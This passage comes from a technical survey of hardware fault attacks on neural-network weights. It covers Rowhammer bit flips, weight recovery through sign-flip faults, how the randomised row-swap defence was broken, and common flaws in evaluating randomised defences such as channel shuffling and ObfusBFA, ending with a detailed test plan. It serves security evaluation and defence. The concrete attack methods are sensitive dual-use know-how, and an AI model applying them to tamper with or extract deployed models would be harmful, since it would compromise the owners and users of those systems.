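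For Ganesan and colleagues' neuron with 64 weights, the rule raises the number of traces needed from 100 to 409,600. At 1,000 traces a second, collecting them would take less than seven minutes. Ganesan and colleagues' experiments can't show which estimate is closer. Their attack on 16 unshuffled weights needed 30 traces, so the rule predicts about 7,700 with full shuffling. They collected 200 and report that even 1,000 made no difference.

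The n² rule is only approximate. The network in *Make Shuffling Great Again* had seven multiplications per neuron in the layer under attack, so by the rule the attack should have needed 49 times a few hundred traces, probably fewer than the 50,000 with which it failed. An attacker can also need fewer traces than the rule predicts by adding up the signal at all n moments in each trace. The sum always contains the targeted calculation, along with about n times as much noise variance, so the number of traces needed grows by a factor of about n instead of n².

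Reshuffling doesn't stop an attacker from collecting measurements of the weights, because the weights stay the same. Dubey and colleagues point out that cryptographic devices usually replace their keys, which limits how many measurements an attacker can make of each key, but machine-learning models have no such mechanism.

### Using faults to read weights

Faults can reveal weights as well as corrupt them. In *SNIFF*, Breier, Jap and colleagues (2020) considered a company that takes a public network and trains only a new last layer. The attacker knows the public layers, has a copy of the device, sees the output probabilities and can reverse the sign of any chosen product or bias in the last layer.

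If a weight w multiplies an input I, reversing the sign of their product lowers the score of the corresponding class by 2Iw. For a class with probability z, the log-odds, ln(z/(1 − z)), fall by the same amount. Therefore

w = (log-odds before the fault − log-odds after it) / 2I.

Recovering each weight takes one fault and two runs of the network. In software experiments on 11 networks, Breier and colleagues recovered the weights with errors of at most 10⁻¹³. The last layer of their ResNet-50 had 20,480 weights and 10 biases, so recovering them all would take 20,490 faults. That is a lot for Rowhammer, but their attacker owns the device and can use other methods. Shuffling the calculations would hide which product each fault had hit, but they did not test this.

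Rowhammer can also leak data, because whether a bit flips depends partly on the data stored nearby, as Saileshwar, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Randomized Row-Swap*. Even a partial leak can help an attacker, since B3FA severely damaged MobileNetV2 with 80% of the weight bits known. An attacker who has learned the weights still needs the current layout to aim a precise flip, but doesn't have to relearn the weights each time the layout changes.

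### Randomised row-swap: from 3.8 years to four hours

Some defences come with an estimate of how long they would withstand continuous attack. Such an estimate can be far wrong, as it was for randomised row-swap. This hardware design, described by Saileshwar and colleagues, protects all of a computer's memory, including any models stored there.

Memory chips refresh their contents every 64 milliseconds. Too many accesses to one row between refreshes can flip bits in neighbouring rows. Saileshwar and colleagues set the limit at 4,800 accesses, the lowest anyone had demonstrated. Their design swaps a row with a randomly chosen one after every 800 accesses. An attacker who doesn't know where the rows have moved would have to land on the same physical location six times between refreshes to reach the limit.

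They modelled this as throwing balls into bins. The attacker can throw about 1,575 balls into 131,072 bins in each interval, and wins if any bin receives six. The chance is about 1 in 1.9 billion, which gives

1.9 billion × 0.064 seconds ≈ 3.8 years.

The result is very sensitive to the number of hits required:

| Accesses before a swap | Hits needed on one place | Expected time to break |
|---|---|---|
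| 960 | 5 | 6.9 days |
| 800 | 6 | 3.8 years |
| 685 | 7 | 762 years |

*Scalable and Secure Row-Swap* (Woo, Saileshwar and Nair, 2023) describes a better attack than random guessing, which Saileshwar and colleagues had assumed was the attacker's best strategy against the original design. Their calculation counted the attacker's accesses but not those the hardware made while moving rows. The design also returned a row to its original place before moving it again, so the extra accesses accumulated there. An attacker could provoke swaps to add to these accesses, and then needed as few as two correct random guesses instead of six.

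The expected time to break the design fell to four hours, about 1/8,000 of the original estimate. This figure comes from a mathematical model, and simulations closely matched it. The time rose to ten days in memory systems that keep rows open between accesses. With a limit of 2,400 accesses instead of 4,800, the attack could succeed within a single 64-millisecond interval. Swapping more often did not make the design secure.

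A similar mistake had led to the invention of row-swap. Earlier defences refreshed the rows next to a heavily used one, and an attack called Half-Double used those refreshes to flip bits in rows farther away.

In the repaired design, the hardware moves a row directly from one random place to the next and later puts rows back gradually. The extra accesses no longer accumulate in one place, and Woo and colleagues estimate that the design would withstand the same attack for more than two years.

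They also proposed a version that counts accesses to each place, including those caused by the defence itself. If a place comes too close to the limit, the system keeps the affected row's data in the processor's cache until the refresh interval ends. The counters make the protection less dependent on the attacker's bad luck and allow less frequent swaps. They should also catch new attacks that still need many accesses to one place. With a limit of 1,200 accesses, the average slowdown was 0.7%, compared with 4% for the original design.

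DNN-Defender also swaps memory rows at random, so any estimate of how long its protection lasts would have to include the accesses its swaps cause.

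## Errors in testing randomised defences and a test that avoids them

A failed attack is evidence for a defence only if the tester ran a good attack. This is hard to judge with a randomised defence, because a sound defence and a badly run attack produce the same results. Researchers studying adversarial examples met this problem first. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference that were supposed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven made the model's gradients useless to the attacker but left most of the underlying weaknesses in place. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly.

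### Checks that expose a weak attack

Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs of a badly run attack, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) expanded them into a long checklist. Most of the checks compare two attacks, one of which should do at least as well as the other. If that attack does worse, the tester needs a better attack before drawing any conclusion about the defence.

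| Check | Version for bit flips |
|---|---|
| A larger budget should not weaken an attack | The best result within 50 flips does at least as much damage as the best within 20 |
| An unlimited attack should succeed | An attacker who may flip any number of bits can write any weights, so accuracy should reach chance |
| A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one | An attacker with the weights can also run every black-box attack |
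| Random search should not find what a gradient search misses | Random flips in the same tensors do less damage than chosen ones |
| Many small steps should beat one large step | Recomputing the gradients after each flip beats choosing all flips at once |
| Doubling the search effort should change little | More images or more candidate bits give about the same result |

The check on budgets needs some care because flipping more bits can do less damage. Flipping the top bit of the code 5 (00000101) changes it by 128 steps, but flipping all eight bits gives 11111010, which is −6, a change of only 11. Since a budget is a limit and the attacker can stop early, the tester should record the most damaging result at any number of flips up to the limit.

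Progressive bit search has failed two of these checks on undefended models. On four networks, Abumandour and colleagues did more damage than the search by flipping random bits in well-chosen tensors. Hector and colleagues got a stronger attack on their C-CNN by confining the search to one layer. If a defence has been tested only against this search, part of its good result may be due to damaging flips that the search misses.

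Carlini and colleagues also advise trying any new attack on a model that the tester has deliberately made easy to attack. For shuffling, this could be a model whose "random" layout only swaps two channels. An attack designed to cope with changing layouts should defeat it easily. But they warn that a useless defence can pass every item on their list.

### Averaging over the defence's random choices

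The flips that do most damage under one random layout may do nothing under the next. Athalye and colleagues deal with this kind of randomness by averaging over many draws of the defence. For a set of flips F and randomly drawn layouts r₁ to rₖ, the attacker looks for the F that maximises

average damage = [L(F, r₁) + L(F, r₂) + … + L(F, rₖ)] / k,

where L is the loss of the defended model after the flips. The attacker does not need the current layout for this, only the ability to generate layouts in the same way as the defender.

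Suppose two candidate flips reduce accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points, under four layouts:

| | Layout 1 | Layout 2 | Layout 3 | Layout 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip A | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Flip B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

An attacker who searches under layout 1 alone picks flip A, which will probably fail, while one who averages over layouts picks flip B. A bit that the shuffle leaves in place, such as one in the last layer's biases, could behave like flip B.

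Athalye and colleagues broke two randomised defences in this way. One switches off neurons at random, and its designers had tested it only with a single step along the gradient from one random draw. Averaging the gradient over ten draws at each step reduced accuracy to 0%. The other defence randomly resizes and pads each image. Its designers' strongest attack, computed over a small fixed set of resizing patterns, left an accuracy of 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew patterns from the full range and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

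The designers' own attack overfitted to its fixed set of patterns. To avoid this, a tester should score the chosen flips on layouts not used in the search.

Averaging helps an attacker less against channel shuffling than against those two defences. If a layer's channels are equally likely to be in any order, a single flip does the same average damage whichever channel position it hits. The shuffle doesn't change the layer, the bit within the weight or the position within each 3 × 3 filter, so the attacker can still choose these, and can also search for combinations of flips that work well under many orders. The published tests of HammerDodger and DeepShuffle include no such search.

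Carlini and colleagues recommend first fixing the random choice at one value and checking that the attack works, then gradually restoring the randomness. For channel shuffling, the correct result of this check is known exactly, because a shuffled network computes the same function as the original. An attacker who knows the order must therefore do as well as on the undefended model.

### Whether randomness helps the defender

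Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that designers of white-box defences should avoid randomness where they can. Their first argument concerns an attacker who submits the same input again and again. If a randomised model classifies the input correctly with probability p each time, the chance of at least one error in N attempts is

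1 − p^N.

With p = 0.9, ten attempts produce at least one error 65% of the time. If the defender had drawn the random numbers once and reused them, the model would have a 10% chance of getting this input wrong, and repeating the input would not help the attacker.

Bit flips differ in that each attempt takes time and the attacker can change the aim. Suppose a critical channel sits in one of 16 places. Changing the layout between attempts helps an attacker who always hits the same place, because that attacker would never succeed against 15 of the 16 fixed layouts but will eventually succeed against a changing one. It hinders an attacker who tries each place in turn, who needs about twice as many attempts as against a fixed layout.

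Lucas and colleagues then fixed the random numbers in three published defences and attacked both the fixed and original versions. Two were about equally robust either way, although one of them, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image, needed at least five copies. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes too. Its accuracy under attack was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with fresh noise. Three patterns were enough to match the original. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the cleaning step.

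The gap between 67% and 88% may also reflect a weakness in the attack. The attack did no better against three known patterns than against fresh noise, even though three patterns are easy to average over and should leave an attacker with little uncertainty. This suggests that the attack performed badly under any change from one step to the next.

Lucas and colleagues want designers to publish a version of their defence without randomness for testing. A channel shuffle with a fixed, public order protects nothing, since its whole effect comes from keeping the order secret. But the same is true of a cipher with a public key table, and Carlini and colleagues accept a defence that relies on a secret if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot extract it. Lucas and colleagues also acknowledge that randomness helps against black-box attacks that learn from repeated queries, which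 is the setting of DeepShuffle. Carlini and colleagues caution that randomised models are the most common reason such attacks fail, so their failure gives little evidence of what a better attack could do.

Removing a defence's randomness also makes a brute-force check possible. Lucas and colleagues exhaustively searched small regions around each image and compared the results with those of a gradient search. On one defence already known to produce misleading gradients, the exhaustive search found 95% of the images that any method could attack, while a gradient search from a single starting point found 63%. On an undefended model, the gradient search found 92%.

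Bit flips suit this approach well because their number is finite. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights. At the 2,370 images a second that Gongye and colleagues measured, flipping the top bit of each weight in turn and running 128 images per flip would take about four hours. Covering all eight bits would take about 32 hours. The tester can do this on the unshuffled network. Since shuffling does not change what the network computes, one sweep gives the effect of each individual flip under every possible order.

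### ObfusBFA's adaptive test

Yan and colleagues tested ObfusBFA against an attacker who knows the method but not the random numbers. ObfusBFA moves the weights by inserting dummy parts, so this attacker flips every bit within x positions of each old address, hoping to include the critical bit. The table gives the accuracy after untargeted attacks, with the replayed attack for comparison.

| Network | Replayed | x = 3 | x = 5 | x = 7 | x = 9 | x = 11 |
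|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 82.53% | 76.11% | 80.20% | 82.14% | 82.14% | 82.14% |
| ResNet-32 | 82.00% | 75.05% | 76.62% | 76.24% | 75.97% | 75.64% |
| ResNet-34 | 83.63% | 85.29% | 82.41% | 81.73% | 83.32% | 83.13% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.85% | 74.36% | 75.84% | 75.83% | 75.83% | 75.87% |
| VGG-16 | 84.39% | 82.74% | 80.55% | 80.21% | 82.58% | 82.59% |

On ResNet-20, accuracy rises from 76.11% to 82.14% as the range grows, so the attacks with the most flips do the least harm. Yan and colleagues explain that most parameters have little influence on the output, and that flipping a wider range is less likely to hit the critical bits effectively. The second reason doesn't hold, because the wider range contains every bit of the narrower one. The attacker in the test has to flip the whole range, including bits whose effects may offset each other.

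An attacker limited to 11 positions could stop at three, so ResNet-20's accuracy under that limit is at most 76.11%. By the same reasoning, the accuracy to report for ResNet-32 is 75.05%, which is more than nine points below its original accuracy. The replayed attack lowers it by about two points.

The success rates of T-BFA, which redirects one class to another, look stranger still:

| Network | Replayed | Adaptive, at every range from 3 to 11 |
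|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8.16% | 0% |
| ResNet-32 | 21.4% | 1.83% |
| ResNet-34 | 10.43% | 22.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| VGG-16 | 1.81% | 1.55% |

Yan and colleagues say that widening the range makes so little difference because targeted attacks need more precise flips. This could explain the constant rates but not the differences between the two columns. On three of the networks, the better-informed attacker did worse, even though it could have used the replayed attack instead.

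One possible explanation is that the two tests used different random layouts and the extra flips had no effect. The rise from 10.43% to 22.9% on ResNet-34 would then be due to chance, and neither number would be a good estimate of the risk. The tables give one figure for each setting and do not show how the results vary across layouts.

The ranges also look far too short to reach the weights that moved. A dummy neuron in an early layer of ResNet-20 adds a filter of 16 × 9 = 144 weights, or 1,152 bits at 8 bits each. Everything stored after it moves by at least that much, about 100 times the reach of the widest range. Even if x counted whole weights instead of bits, the widest range would extend only 11 weights, well short of 144. In most cases the attacker was probably flipping unrelated bits near the old address.

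The test therefore leaves out the attackers who would gain most from knowing the method. One could work out the most likely displacements and aim there. Another could generate many layouts and search for flips that do damage under most of them. In a later version of the paper, Yan and colleagues describe their adaptive tests as a "strong empirical upper bound" on the risk, but the damage from one attack is a lower bound, because a better attack may do more.

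### Testing with the attack the defence expects

The most common error in this literature is replaying an old attack. In 2019, Carlini criticised DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing defences, for testing every defence with attacks made for undefended models. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to such attacks a bare minimum. HammerDodger's experiments and the main ObfusBFA tests cover only this minimum. An attack designed for the defence can do far more damage, as the Aegis study showed in its tests of fixed exits.

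The replayed tests of ObfusBFA have a subtler flaw. ObfusBFA rejects any layout that would leave a sensitive weight at an address where the original model had one, and it finds those weights by ranking gradients. Progressive bit search, the attack in the test, also ranks by gradient, so the defender in effect knows in advance which weights the attack will target. Carlini and colleagues warn of a similar mistake with adversarial examples, where a defence trained on one attack looks stronger than it is when tested on the same attack.

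An attacker who has read the algorithm also knows from the rejection rule that the most sensitive weights cannot be at the old addresses, yet the adaptive attack centres all its flips on them. A fairer test would choose flips by a method the defence does not use, such as picking the sign bits of the largest weights. It would also report results without the rejection rule, to show how much of the protection comes from random movement alone.

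### Leaving out crashes

ObfusBFA also protects program code, and Yan and colleagues tested this protection with an attacker who flips bits around the old positions of vulnerable instructions. The attacker takes into account that compilers align code in 16-byte steps. Crashes and timeouts became more frequent, though Yan and colleagues give no figure for the crashes. Accuracy did not fall in any setting, and they concluded that the attacker could not bypass the defence.

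A test can measure accuracy only on runs that finish. Suppose 40 of 100 runs crash and the other 60 classify 97% of images correctly. The reported accuracy is 97%, but users get a correct answer only 58% of the time. Crashes also reduce the number of runs in which wrong answers could appear, so a test with many crashes gives weaker evidence about accuracy than a test of the same size without crashes.

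A tester should record whether each run gave right answers, gave wrong answers, was stopped by an alarm, or ended in a crash or timeout, and should report each outcome as a share of all runs started.

This test, too, may have missed the moved code. The flips reached at most 77 positions beyond an old address, but ObfusBFA inserted about 4,900 to 63,600 one-byte instructions into the mathematics library.

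### Averages that hide the worst case

When Gongye and colleagues replayed attacks on shuffled networks, average accuracy stayed high, but the gap between the lowest and highest results was wide. They added a monitor to HammerDodger because of this gap. The average alone would not have shown that the monitor was needed.

Suppose a network with 92.6% accuracy falls to 10% under one layout in 16 and keeps its full accuracy under the other 15. The average is 87.4%, the same as if accuracy fell by about five points under every layout. An operator might tolerate a steady five-point loss, but when one layout is catastrophic, the attacker only has to keep trying until the network collapses. The share of layouts under which the attack reaches its goal distinguishes the two cases.

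Averaging over attacks causes a similar problem, and Carlini also criticised DEEPSEC for this. Athalye and colleagues suggest taking the most effective attack for each input before averaging over inputs. For bit flips, the tester can take the most effective attack on each network. Across the five networks in the T-BFA table, the replayed attack has an average success rate of 8.4% and the adaptive one 5.3%. Taking the more successful attack on each network gives an average of 10.9%.

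### What zero successes prove

If an attack never succeeds in n independent trials, its true success rate may still be above zero. A rate of p produces no successes with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trials without a success | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
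| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

An attack that failed 20 times out of 20 could still have a true success rate of nearly 14%. At that rate, an attacker who can keep trying would need about seven attempts on average to succeed.

An attack's chance of working against channel shuffling is often smaller than this. If an attack works under one layout in 256, a test with 20 layouts will miss it 92% of the time, and a tester needs about 765 layouts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Random trials are very unlikely to find the rarest failures. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion runs, for which a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attack that searches for the failure can have a much higher chance of finding it.

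The trials also have to be independent, which means drawing a new random layout for each one. ObfusBFA reduced the success rate of a one-flip backdoor attack to 0% on three networks. Each 0% is a share of images, and all the images run through a network under one layout test the same draw. If Yan and colleagues drew one layout per network, they ran only three independent trials, and the attack could still work under as many as 63% of layouts.

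None of these limits allows for a better attack. They cover only chance variation in the attack that the tester ran.

### A test plan for channel shuffling

The following plan tests channel shuffling on an 8-bit ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. The claim to be tested is that an attacker who does not know the current layout and can flip at most 68 bits will push accuracy below 50% under fewer than 1% of layouts. The 68-bit limit allows one flip per memory page the model fills. The tester makes all the flips in software and may choose any stored parameter, including biases.

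**Attackers.** The plan covers every cell of the grid of what an attacker may know.

| Has the weights? | Knowledge of the defence | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | Flips computed by progressive bit search on the unshuffled network |
| Yes | Method | Search for the greatest average damage over random layouts, first in the whole network and then in each layer alone |
| Yes | Method and layout | Progressive bit search on the shuffled network |
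| No | None | Random flips, confined to one kind of tensor at a time |
| No | Method | Trial and error through queries, measuring each candidate under several layouts |
| No | Method and layout | The same trial and error with the layout held still |

The test includes the two attackers who know the layout to check that the attacks work. They should need about as many flips as they do on the undefended network. If they need many more, the tester has made a mistake and should find it before going on.

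To allow for variation between seeds, the tester trains five networks that differ only in their random seed and attacks each with and without shuffling. Each attack runs five times per network, with a different set of 256 images each time, which gives 25 sets of flips per attacker and budget.

The attacker gets budgets of 5, 12, 28, 68 and 500 flips. Twelve is roughly the most that Gongye and colleagues consider realistic, and 28 is the average number that ruined an undefended ResNet-20. The budget of 500 is more than the defence claims to withstand, but it shows how quickly the protection weakens. A further run with no limit should reduce accuracy to chance. The attacker's goals are to push accuracy below 75%, 50%, 25% and 11% and, in a targeted attack, to make the model classify one class as another.

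**Layouts.** The averaging attacker starts with ten random layouts per step and doubles that number until the results stop improving. Athalye and colleagues found ten sufficient against the defence that switches off neurons. The tester then scores each set of flips on 1,000 new layouts with 1,000 test images. This takes 25 million classifications per attacker and budget, or about three hours at the speed Gongye and colleagues measured.

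For every set of flips and every layout, the tester records the accuracy, the most frequent answer, the numbers of flips and queries, and any crash or timeout. The main results are the share of layouts under which the attack reached each goal and the accuracy under the worst 1% of layouts. The tester runs the whole test first without a monitor, then again with the monitor running, and in the second round also records the number of alarms and how long wrong answers lasted before each reload.

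**Refuting the claim.** If the true failure rate for a set of flips were 1%, 16 or more failures in 1,000 layouts would occur about 5% of the time. With so many sets, a few will reach 16 failures by chance, so the tester reruns any that do on 10,000 new layouts. The claim is refuted if any set from an attacker who lacks the layout produces more than 130 failures in the rerun, even on only one network. A true rate of 1% would produce that many failures less than once in 500 tests.

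Four or fewer failures in 1,000 layouts support a failure rate below 1% for that set of flips. With 5 to 15 failures, more layouts are needed. Support for this rate in all five networks would still be weak evidence about others, because up to 45% of networks trained in the same way could have a weakness that none of the five shows.

A refutation is most likely to come from the last layer's biases. HammerDodger's shuffle doesn't move them, so a bit flip that works there under one layout will work under every layout.
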